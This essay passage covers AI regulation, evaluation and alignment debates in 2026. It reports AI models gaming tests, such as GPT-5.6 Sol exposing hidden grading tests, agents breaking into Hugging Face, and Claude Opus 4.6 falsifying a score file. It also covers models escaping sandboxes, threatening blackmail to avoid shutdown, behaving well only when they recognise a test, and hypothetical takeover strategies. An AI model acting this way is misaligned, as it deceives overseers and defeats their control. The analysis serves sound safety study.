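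The group also thinks widespread adoption matters less than adoption by a few powerful organisations, above all AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies don't need outside permission to use their latest models in research on the next ones.

Adoption figures fit both accounts. In July 2026, 22 per cent of American firms used AI, according to the US Census Bureau's business survey, a modest share for a technology that had dominated the news for over three years. But ChatGPT alone had about 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one person in seven. Neither figure measures how much AI is used, since a firm may use it for one minor task and a weekly user may ask a single question. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point about data from August 2024, when 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

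Institutions are adopting AI slowly and individuals quickly, but the AI Act's high-risk duties apply mostly to products made for a sensitive purpose, such as a diagnostic tool for hospitals. A doctor who describes a patient's symptoms to a general chatbot is using a product that its maker does not sell for diagnosis. Because formal tools are spreading slowly, postponing the duties until 2027 does less harm, but the duties may never cover much of doctors' use of AI.

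### When one user is enough

The argument from slow adoption works for harms that grow with the number of users. If a hiring program discriminates against older applicants, the damage depends on how many employers use it. A regulator who acts when 5 per cent of employers have bought it can prevent most of the harm.

A cyberattack needs only one user, and the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in had no customers. If OpenAI's own test counts as a "use" of the model, then use can be dangerous before it spreads, and institutions don't have the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor promise them. The same applies when an attacker downloads an open-weight model.

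Slow adoption can even make such harms worse, because hospitals are slow to install software fixes for the same reasons that they are slow to buy diagnostic tools, while attackers don't have to wait for procurement approval. Narayanan and Kapoor want society to prepare for catastrophic risks by becoming more resilient, which would include fixing software, but the speed limits they describe also apply to that work.

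Their argument therefore supports patience with many of the uses on the AI Act's high-risk list. It gives much weaker support for patience with the most capable models, where a single developer or attacker can do serious damage.

### Early rules with the wrong design

Critics of early regulation worry that lawmakers will write a mistaken idea of the technology into law. The EU avoided this only because its procedures were slow. If it had adopted the Commission's draft within a year, it would have had a new law that regulated AI systems by their intended purpose just as ChatGPT made that approach inadequate.

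The Act's focus on models that reach the market may also be a flaw. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article on the Act's scope, which covers providers who place general-purpose models on the EU market. This approach suits ordinary products, which mostly cause harm after they are sold, but AI models can cause harm during testing, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think this puts testing out of the Commission's reach.

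The Commission could rely on Article 55 of the Act, which requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks from developing those models, as well as from selling and using them. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument looks easier to make about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, than about the prototype, which it never sold. Nobody will know whether the argument works until the Commission makes it and a court rules on it.

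Early rules also cost money, even when they are badly aimed. Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously the concern that the EU's high-risk requirements may lead to "runaway bureaucracy", and a small European company can afford lawyers much less easily than OpenAI can. But waiting has the drawback Collingridge identified, which is that companies choose the design in the meantime and it becomes hard to change.

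### General duties and liability

Lawmakers can avoid some of this by writing a general duty, which sets the result a company must achieve but not the method. The AI Act's detailed high-risk rules were in the Commission's first proposal but will begin in December 2027 at the earliest. Its broader duties for general-purpose models were added late but began in August 2025. They did not depend on a full set of technical standards. Experts wrote a Code of Practice to explain how companies could comply. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, just over three weeks before the duties began, and it can be updated without a new law.

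An app called DeepNude was producing fake nudes of real women in 2019. In January 2026, after Grok made sexualised images that spread on Musk's social network X, the Commission immediately opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, an older law that obliges large platforms to control risks in general. Lawmakers then added a specific ban on AI-generated non-consensual nudes to the AI Act. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), about ten months after the investigation began and seven years after DeepNude. The older law let officials act much sooner against a platform, but it did not make it illegal to sell an app like DeepNude.

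The new ban itself contains a general standard. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a company may not sell a system that foreseeably produces these images unless it has adequate safeguards, which should reflect "the state of the art". As filters improve, companies will have to improve theirs, without another vote in Parliament.

General duties leave more for officials to decide. Companies may not know how much protection is enough, and a regulator with 36 evaluators has to judge the work of developers with far more staff and better access to the models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that several civil society groups wrote an open letter to EU leaders, asking that the EU be able to verify what developers declare about their own models. Companies can also decline to sign the code. Meta has not signed it, so it must show that it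 complies in some other way (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

Liability goes further, because a court can order the maker of an AI product to pay for an injury even if officials never foresaw that kind of harm. A company that expects to pay has a reason to look for dangers before the government does. This is the best argument for Jensen Huang's claim that existing law is enough. The EU strengthened that incentive in 2024 with a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until December 2026 to put it into national law.

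But victims have to know who harmed them, and developers took about three months to report some of the 2026 intrusions. The directive compensates individuals for harm from defective products on the market, so it would probably not help a company like Hugging Face after an attack by an unreleased prototype. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence under ordinary law. The threat of a lawsuit is even weaker for the largest harms, because a developer cannot pay more than it owns.

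## When models outgrow the tools used to check them

Courts deciding whether a developer was careless, officials enforcing the AI Act and companies applying their own safety thresholds all need to know what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. They learn this mostly from tests. People who fear that AI capabilities can grow faster than human understanding expect the tests to become uninformative just when they matter most. The evidence from 2026 is good enough to check parts of that claim.

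Understanding an AI system can mean predicting what it will be able to do, explaining how it does it, or verifying that a particular piece of its work is right. People can often do some of these without the others. Doctors could predict that aspirin would relieve most headaches, and patients could verify that it had, for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how the drug works. Likewise, a model that nobody can explain may be safe to use as long as people can predict its behaviour or verify its work, and the danger is greatest when they can do neither.

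### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon is an attempt at prediction. METR's researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), when leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, running from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. In simplified form, a model with a horizon of *h* hours completes a task that takes a person *t* hours with probability

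*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, whatever the value of *b*. If *b* is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes 80 per cent of 4-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 64-hour tasks.

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only five take 16 hours or longer. If a model completes nearly everything shorter, its estimate depends heavily on those five, and a different result on one of them changes the success rate in that group by 20 percentage points. On 8 May, 99 days after announcing the larger set, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned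 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Harder tasks take a lot of work to prepare. Suppose METR wanted 20 new tasks of 40 hours each and had three experts attempt every one. The attempts would take 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. If the horizon doubled every four months, the best model would go from 16 hours to 40 in just over five months. METR could finish sooner by hiring more people, but it would have to start long before it needed the new tasks to test a model.

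Results below 16 hours are uncertain too. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in the human times could lower the leading models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, with a range of 0 to 60 per cent. Horizons also vary by type of work. In a list of the measure's limitations, METR (2026) puts them 40 to 100 times lower for computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen than for software, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Success also varies among software tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours, but it always completed about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed another third.

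These errors are small compared with the growth in horizons since 2019, so the trend is real. They matter much more to a company deciding whether a model is just above or below a safety threshold.

### A score that depended on how testers counted cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests METR would use for grading. In another, Sol extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's measured horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

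| How METR treated cheating | Estimated 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of about 4.6 doublings. That equals 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months, or 32 months if they double every seven. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and leaving it out removes several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*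 compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

METR published its result on 26 June. Fifteen days later, agents running on Sol and a research prototype broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a different test. METR's description of the earlier cheating would have been more useful for foreseeing that attack than an accurate time horizon.

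METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly more capable at software and research than the best existing models, and that it had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The judgement was reasonable, but an outside tester whose own measurement fails has to rely on the company it is testing. OpenAI also had the right to review the text before publication. METR says the review did not alter its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

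### Models that recognise a test

Tests of how models behave have another weakness, which longer tasks would not fix. The *International AI Safety Report* noted that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some may behave well only in tests. METR saw Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports evidence of this from a staged scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened to blackmail him, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. Its internal activity, however, showed patterns linked to the words "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything. When Anthropic's researchers switched off those patterns and reran the scenario, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

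This was one contrived scenario, and switching off part of a network may disturb more than the researchers intended. Anthropic says only that awareness of the test may have been part of the reason for the good behaviour. Even so, the experiment is more direct evidence of this than a model's remark that something looks like a test, because the model's behaviour changed when the researchers switched off part of the network.

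A rough calculation shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests can weaken the evidence from them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of cases in a certain kind of real situation. If it cannot recognise tests, its chance of passing 100 of them without a fault is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, so a clean record would be excellent evidence of safety. Now suppose it recognises 95 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. It then misbehaves in only 0.5 per cent of tests, and its chance of a clean record rises to 0.995^100, or 61 per cent. Testers could then conclude almost nothing from a clean record.

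METR was reassured that the faults it saw in Sol were so obvious, because developers who catch cheating and clumsy concealment would probably catch something worse. If later models show far fewer faults, METR may become more worried, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. In OpenAI's re-creation of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, GPT-6 Astra left every outside system alone. Astra may be better behaved than Sol, or it may have recognised the set-up. The score alone is not enough to tell which, so a developer would need evidence from real use or from inside the model.

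### The race to explain models

Interpretability researchers try to find the evidence inside the model itself. The work is hard because nobody designs a model's inner workings. Engineers choose a general structure and the training data, and the training process adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. Dario Amodei compares this process to growing a plant, because people set the conditions but cannot predict or easily explain the exact shape that results.

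In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei writes that models are hard to interpret mainly because they represent more concepts than they have individual units, so most units respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere found a mathematical way to separate some of the concepts. Anthropic identified more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. Researchers also traced a few chains of reasoning. When someone asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, activity representing Dallas set off activity representing Texas, which helped produce the answer, Austin.

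Amodei described a "race between interpretability and model intelligence" and thought intelligence was ahead. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems". He also bet that within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, it would work like a medical scan, a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced systems. But he expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, three to nine years before such a scan would be ready. Amodei hoped that restricting chip exports to China would give democracies a lead of a year or two, some of which they could use for interpretability, but even the full lead would not close the gap. Still, he thought each partial advance would make a good outcome more likely.

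The best-known advance of 2026 was the method behind the blackmail experiment, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) described in July. For every word in Claude's vocabulary, researchers find the pattern of internal activity that makes Claude more likely to write that word later. They can then list the words whose patterns are active at a given moment, including words Claude never writes.

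To test whether the patterns affect the model's answers, the researchers altered them. They asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" became active, though neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. When they removed the most active of these patterns, the model still wrote fluently but could barely do multi-step reasoning.

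The method also detected misconduct. In an audit before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that recorded the score. The pattern for "manipulation" became active as the model wrote the false numbers. Another model, which researchers had trained to sabotage code, showed patterns for "secretly" and "fraud" even when its responses to ordinary requests looked unremarkable.

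In 2025 Amodei complained that researchers could not catch a model "red-handed" in a deceitful thought. This method comes close to doing that, but it is still far short of reliably detecting most problems. The patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and the method finds only concepts that match a single token, the word or piece of a word that a model handles as one unit. Researchers had planted the sabotage themselves, and anyone could have inspected the altered score file. Developers would need to know how often the method misses faults that nobody planted, and a handful of successes is not enough to measure that. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, has independently reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model, so the evidence for the basic result does not come only from Anthropic.

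Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, thinks safety shouldn't depend on interpretability tools keeping up with models. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* he calls interpretability neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. He argues that people already hold corporations and large computer programs to specifications, regulations and contracts without fully understanding them. He also suspects that models work in messy ways, so an explanation simple enough for people to follow would fail in some cases, and one that held 99.999 per cent of the time would be too complicated to explain much. For safety, he would choose reliability over a simple explanation. He accepts that interpretability helps with diagnosis, for example by showing which of two training methods produces more deception, and says he may be wrong about the rest.

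The July results fit Barak's view fairly well, since they are useful for diagnosis but not yet reliable enough to control a model. His alternative has a gap, though. A specification protects people only if somebody can tell whether the model meets it, and a model that can distinguish tests from actual use can comply only during tests. Barak would put more effort into detecting misconduct in actual use, which would avoid this problem for harms that people can notice and reverse. If the harm is irreversible, people would have to detect the misconduct before the damage occurs, when the model's internals may be the only evidence available. Interpretability is therefore more necessary for a system that could stop people from regaining control than for a customer service agent.

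### Seven hundred mathematics papers

In mathematics, people can verify work they cannot follow. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says they form 372 families of related results and came from roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

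Even experts could not understand some of the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, and the reply called it a serious hallucination. Sol could also be wrong, so asking another chatbot does not establish whether the result is correct.

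A reader can check a proof written in Lean without following the argument. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the whole proof if one step fails. The reader only has to make sure that the statement at the top, with its definitions, is the theorem in question. That means reading a page or so of definitions, which is much easier than reading hundreds of pages of proof, and the checks are just as strict when the author is far cleverer than the reader. This is the best evidence that people can safely use work beyond their understanding.

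But only about 42 per cent of the main results had such a check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found just one with a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publication and also revised 14 others. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the problems, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

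Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 of those results had no Lean proof and would need to be checked by hand. At a month of a specialist's time for each, checking them would take 18 years of work, though the model produced them with the equivalent of 27 days of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The maintainers of open-source software had the same trouble checking Anthropic's bug reports.

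Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Even if every success were verified, mathematicians would need to compare the problems the model solved with those it didn't to predict what it will be able to do next.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves out

A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but not that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with a school-level example: the expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is −1 or more. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 it gives −1 and the original gives 1. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, Astra used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and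 Lean accepted the result. Someone told only that the proof had passed would wrongly assume that the written argument was sound.

The same thing seems to have happened on a much larger scale. In September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down by giving a fluid infinite speed. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean all but guaranteed that the proof was correct. Bastounis and his colleagues compared the Lean code with the paper and found that they differ. One estimate in the paper requires information about four more derivatives (successive rates of change) than it controls. The matching Lean result requires five, so Lean verified a weaker statement than the paper makes. Elsewhere, both a bound and the argument for it differ.

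The three do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true. But a mathematician who builds on the paper's stronger estimate is relying on a result that no computer has checked, and a reader who wants to know why the theorem is true has to learn it from an unchecked explanation.

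Anyone who trusts a model's account of its own conduct takes a similar risk. Even when the result is right, the model may have reached it in a different way than it describes.

Secrecy can prevent even this much checking. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had solved part of another famous problem, about the Yang-Mills theory that physicists use to describe particles. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee prudently wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, but until then nobody else can look for mistakes.

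### Why safety claims rarely have such a checker

Lean works because a theorem has an exact statement and mathematicians have agreed on the rules for proving it. The claim that a model will not help anyone build a biological weapon has no exact statement, because nobody has an exact definition of "help". Whether an answer helps depends on what the person already knows, what equipment they have and what they do next, none of which is inside the model. There are also practically unlimited ways to phrase a request. Barak makes a related point about aviation, where engineers can track a single outcome, such as whether the aircraft landed safely. A general-purpose AI system, by contrast, can go wrong in about as many ways as people can.

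Engineers can check some narrower claims mechanically, such as by proving that a small program meets its specification. The hidden string in each of OpenAI's hacking tasks was also easy to check, but it was only a proxy for skill at exploiting a flaw, and the agents found another way to produce it. Lean is much harder to cheat this way because a valid proof is what the mathematician asked for, as long as the theorem is stated correctly. Most safety tests are more like the hidden string. They measure something that usually accompanies safe behaviour, and a capable enough model may find a way to produce it without behaving safely.

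Without a mechanical checker, a person or a weaker AI system has to judge the work. This can work, since judging is often easier than doing, and overseers did catch the obvious faults in GPT-5.6 Sol. But *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that weaker overseers do worse as the gap in ability grows. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. Developers who plan to have AI do safety research will need to judge that research too, and very little of it can be written as a theorem that a machine could check.

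## Superintelligence, the case without a precedent

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so this case has no dates to compare and no accidents to study. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and Soares is its president. Even if Pinker and LeCun are right that engineers learn from accidents, in Yudkowsky and Soares's view nobody would survive this one to learn from it.

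### Before and after

Their argument has six steps:

1. Developers train an AI system instead of designing its inner workings, so they can't be sure what aims it ends up with.
2. While the system is too weak to overpower people, they can see it fail and correct it.
3. If companies keep making AI more capable, some system or group of systems will eventually be able to overpower everyone.
4. If such a system's aims conflict with human survival, it will win, and nobody will be able to correct the fault.
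5. The methods that keep its aims acceptable must therefore work the first time a system has that power, although developers could test them only on systems that didn't.
6. Having that power changes what a system can gain by misbehaving, so its good conduct beforehand is weak evidence of good conduct afterwards.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers will almost certainly fail with their present understanding, and that governments should stop all work towards superintelligence.

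AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) includes the comparison with evolution that Yudkowsky and Soares use to support the first step. Early humans who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, so evolution favoured people who liked the taste of sugar. Their descendants then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Similarly, an AI rewarded when people express approval may be helpful as long as helpfulness is the easiest way to win approval. With more power, it might find it easier to drug people so that they express happiness. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect the AI to hate people, but it could still harm them, just as people destroy orangutans' forests for the land even though most wish orangutans no harm.

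*A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the book's website, gives the clearest example of the problem with testing. Suppose you are considering making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country. As a trial, you make him mock dictator of your town, and he behaves well. But the townspeople were watching and could have thrown him out, so you have learned little about what he will do when he can order the army to intimidate parliament. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the "King Lear problem", after the king who had to judge his daughters' loyalty before he gave them his power.

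Developers might try to get round the problem by fooling an AI into thinking that it could take over, then training it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to be fooled differs from one too capable to be fooled. Being told that you have a weapon also differs from having built one and understanding how it works. Interpretability might help developers predict what a system would do with real power, but they would need a theory of how its thinking changes as it becomes more capable, and nobody could test that theory in advance. Developers could also build several superintelligences to police one another, but this too would have to work the first time.

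Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes get things right on the first try, as the designers of space probes have done. Those designers had reliable tools and theories that made strong predictions, and Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers have neither.

### Why slow progress may not help

Yudkowsky and Soares think it hardly matters whether AI improves gradually or makes a sudden step from harmless to unstoppable. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes their comparison with captive dragons, which may grow up quickly or slowly, but once they are mature, "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you."

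This could happen with AI. Suppose an AI's chance of seizing control starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a month, and the AI will try only when its chance reaches 90 per cent. It would do nothing suspicious for 89 months and then act. Its conduct would change suddenly even though its capability had risen steadily.

That result depends on the AI being patient, able to estimate its chances, and good at hiding its aims. Developers replace their models every few months, so an AI that waits may lose its opportunity to a successor with different aims. If it tried when its chance of success was only 10 per cent, people would have a 90 per cent chance of stopping it and would get a very clear warning. The argument therefore shows only that gradual progress doesn't guarantee a warning.

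Yudkowsky and Soares also think a long record of success cannot settle the matter, and give Newton's laws of motion as an example. For two centuries those laws made excellent predictions about everything from falling objects to the tides, with only tiny exceptions, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. If aliens had offered humanity great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery and threatened destruction for failing, scientists would have pointed to their many successful predictions. The delivery would have failed, because Newton's laws break down at speeds close to that of light. To prevent this, a regulator would have had to refuse the offer because of the slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

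The example shows that a theory can succeed everywhere people have tested it and fail outside that range, but not that this usually happens. Newton's laws have since worked for thousands of machines that Newton never imagined. Whether a superintelligence is more like a new machine or a journey near the speed of light depends on what changes when an AI becomes able to take over, which is what the critics dispute.

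### Would a dangerous AI give itself away?

Boaz Barak, who has also worked on safety at OpenAI, doubts that there is a hidden final step. In his version of the story there are many Bobs, each more capable than the last. The first does an intern's work, later ones manage teams of other Bobs, and eventually one really is mayor of a town and another governs a province. The danger would stay hidden only if every Bob concealed his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak finds very unlikely. He expects any tendency to act covertly to grow or shrink gradually from one model to the next, so that developers would notice it long before a model could take over.

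Each model would also have many copies, and several companies would have models of similar ability. Even if every copy judged its chances correctly, some would probably get caught. Barak doesn't think success is guaranteed, or that present methods will be good enough for much stronger systems. But if AI does cause a catastrophe, he expects that people will have missed many chances to prevent it.

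The events of 2026 mostly fit his account. OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandboxes several times and discussed the Hugging Face break-in openly on a message board, so people could see that something was wrong without looking inside a model.

Other safety researchers answer that developers train their models against the misconduct they catch, which may leave the rest untouched. Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which tests can detect 90. Training removes 81 of those 90 and none of the other 10. The tests now find only 9 faults, but the model still has 19. If the developer repeats this with each generation, the test results keep improving while the hidden faults remain. In the worst case, the training also teaches models to hide their misconduct.

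Barak accepts that developers might explain away a series of growing failures, so he and his critics agree that warnings alone don't protect anyone. They disagree about whether a fault that matters in a superintelligence would have appeared earlier in a milder form.

### The complaint that nothing could refute the theory

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, have a more basic objection, which is that the theory makes no testable predictions about existing AI. Yudkowsky and Soares count a model's bad behavior as support for the theory, but say that a well-behaved model may only be playing a role. The three critics compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Such a plot is possible, but nobody should believe in it without specific evidence.

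Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated at programming tasks or flattered users, and the abuse that Grok posted in July 2025. They say these cases fit their claim that AI systems develop alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans do all of these things, and that most chatbot conversations contain none of them.

They also reject the comparison between AI training and evolution. Natural selection can change an animal's behaviour only through its genes, which contain none of what the animal learns in its lifetime. Training directly adjusts every connection in an AI's network, so they think it is closer to the way a person learns. For example, someone who grows up in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

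Their main evidence that AI can become safe through repeated correction is that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. OpenAI achieved this without any grand theory of alignment, by releasing models, watching what went wrong and fixing it. They expect the same process to continue while AI passes through a long middle range of power, in which it would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world, as Microsoft is today.

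Microsoft is a doubtful example because it is made up of people, most of whom would refuse to help it seize power. The objection about testing is stronger, because a theory that fits both good and bad behaviour in today's models gets little support from either. That behaviour therefore doesn't justify Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty.

But the optimists have a similar problem, because all the successful corrections from GPT-1 to GPT-5 were made on systems that could not have overpowered anyone. They are evidence about more powerful systems only if the methods also work on those systems, which is the point in dispute. Mechanize's founders also have a commercial interest in the answer, and they open their essay by noting that critics think their company's work will destroy the world.

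### Checkpoints on the way

Other critics expect an approaching disaster to be visible from outside, whatever happens inside the models. In a 2023 article in the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that AI depends on people for electricity, chips, cables and repairs. An AI that killed us would soon stop working unless machines already ran the mines, ships, power stations and chip factories. Robotics advances far more slowly than software, so automating all of these would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step. The four see similar "natural checkpoints" in any decision to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction, and in the building of data centres, which also requires people.

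In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) expects social disruption to act as a warning too. Jobs may disappear, scams may spread and terrorists may use AI to make biological weapons. A frightened public could then demand strict laws long before anyone builds a superintelligence. He also criticises the book's central story, in which an AI called Sable takes over. Sable's developers hardly test it, governments have no meaningful rules for AI, and investigators who detect its cyberattacks always blame human hackers. After the Hugging Face break-in, it is hard to imagine investigators never suspecting an AI.

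Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks. Kraus rightly says that such a sweeping claim would need a book of its own. The aviation industry responded well to the Comet crashes, and biologists acted before any shock had occurred.

Still, a checkpoint helps only if people stop at it. Companies have built data centres as fast as they could since 2023, and few people have treated that as a reason to pause. Even without robots, an AI could get past some of these checkpoints by persuading or paying people to work for it. According to AI Frontiers, one language model with an account on X acquired more than $50 million in cryptocurrency after asking its followers for money to hire a server. The physical obstacles are a good reason to doubt that the first dangerous AI could quickly exterminate humanity, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep control, since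 an AI that needed human workers could still direct them.

### Does evidence from weaker systems carry over?

Most of these replies concern whether what we learn from earlier AI behaviour will still apply once AI has real power. Yudkowsky and Soares think real power creates a new situation, so an AI's earlier behaviour reveals little about what comes next. Barak and Mechanize's founders think the situation will change gradually, so lessons from each model will mostly apply to the next.

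Kraus asks why there should be a clean break between AI that is weak enough to study safely and the first AI that can't be stopped. One reason, he suggests, is that machine intelligence may jump after crossing some threshold, much as human intelligence far surpassed chimpanzee intelligence once our brains had grown several times larger. Without such a jump, he thinks developers could keep using each generation to make the next one safer.

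I don't think the argument depends on a jump, as the example of the patient AI shows. But a jump would make the argument much stronger, because people would have less evidence from systems that were nearly as capable. If developers could instead work for years with AI just below the dangerous level, they might learn a lot about how it behaves when it has a little real power. One commenter on MIRI's essay *The Problem* estimates that three years with near-human AI would make a takeover look about a third as likely. This is only a personal estimate, but it illustrates why the pace of AI research matters.

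### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It has not found a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

The two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would take 74 per cent of the original time, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to eliminate half of the working time, and even a small remaining share of slow human work can limit the overall speed.

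The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why it might not. Each improvement to AI can help researchers find the next, but the easy discoveries come first, so further progress takes more effort. Without extra people or computing power, AI research accelerates only if the help from AI grows faster than the difficulty of finding new improvements.

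They express this as a sum of two effects. Let *a* be the percentage change in the rate of new discoveries when existing algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, leaving aside any help from AI. Let *b* be the percentage by which the same improvement raises AI capability, and *c* the percentage by which 1 per cent more capability raises the rate of new discoveries. Progress accelerates by itself when

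*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

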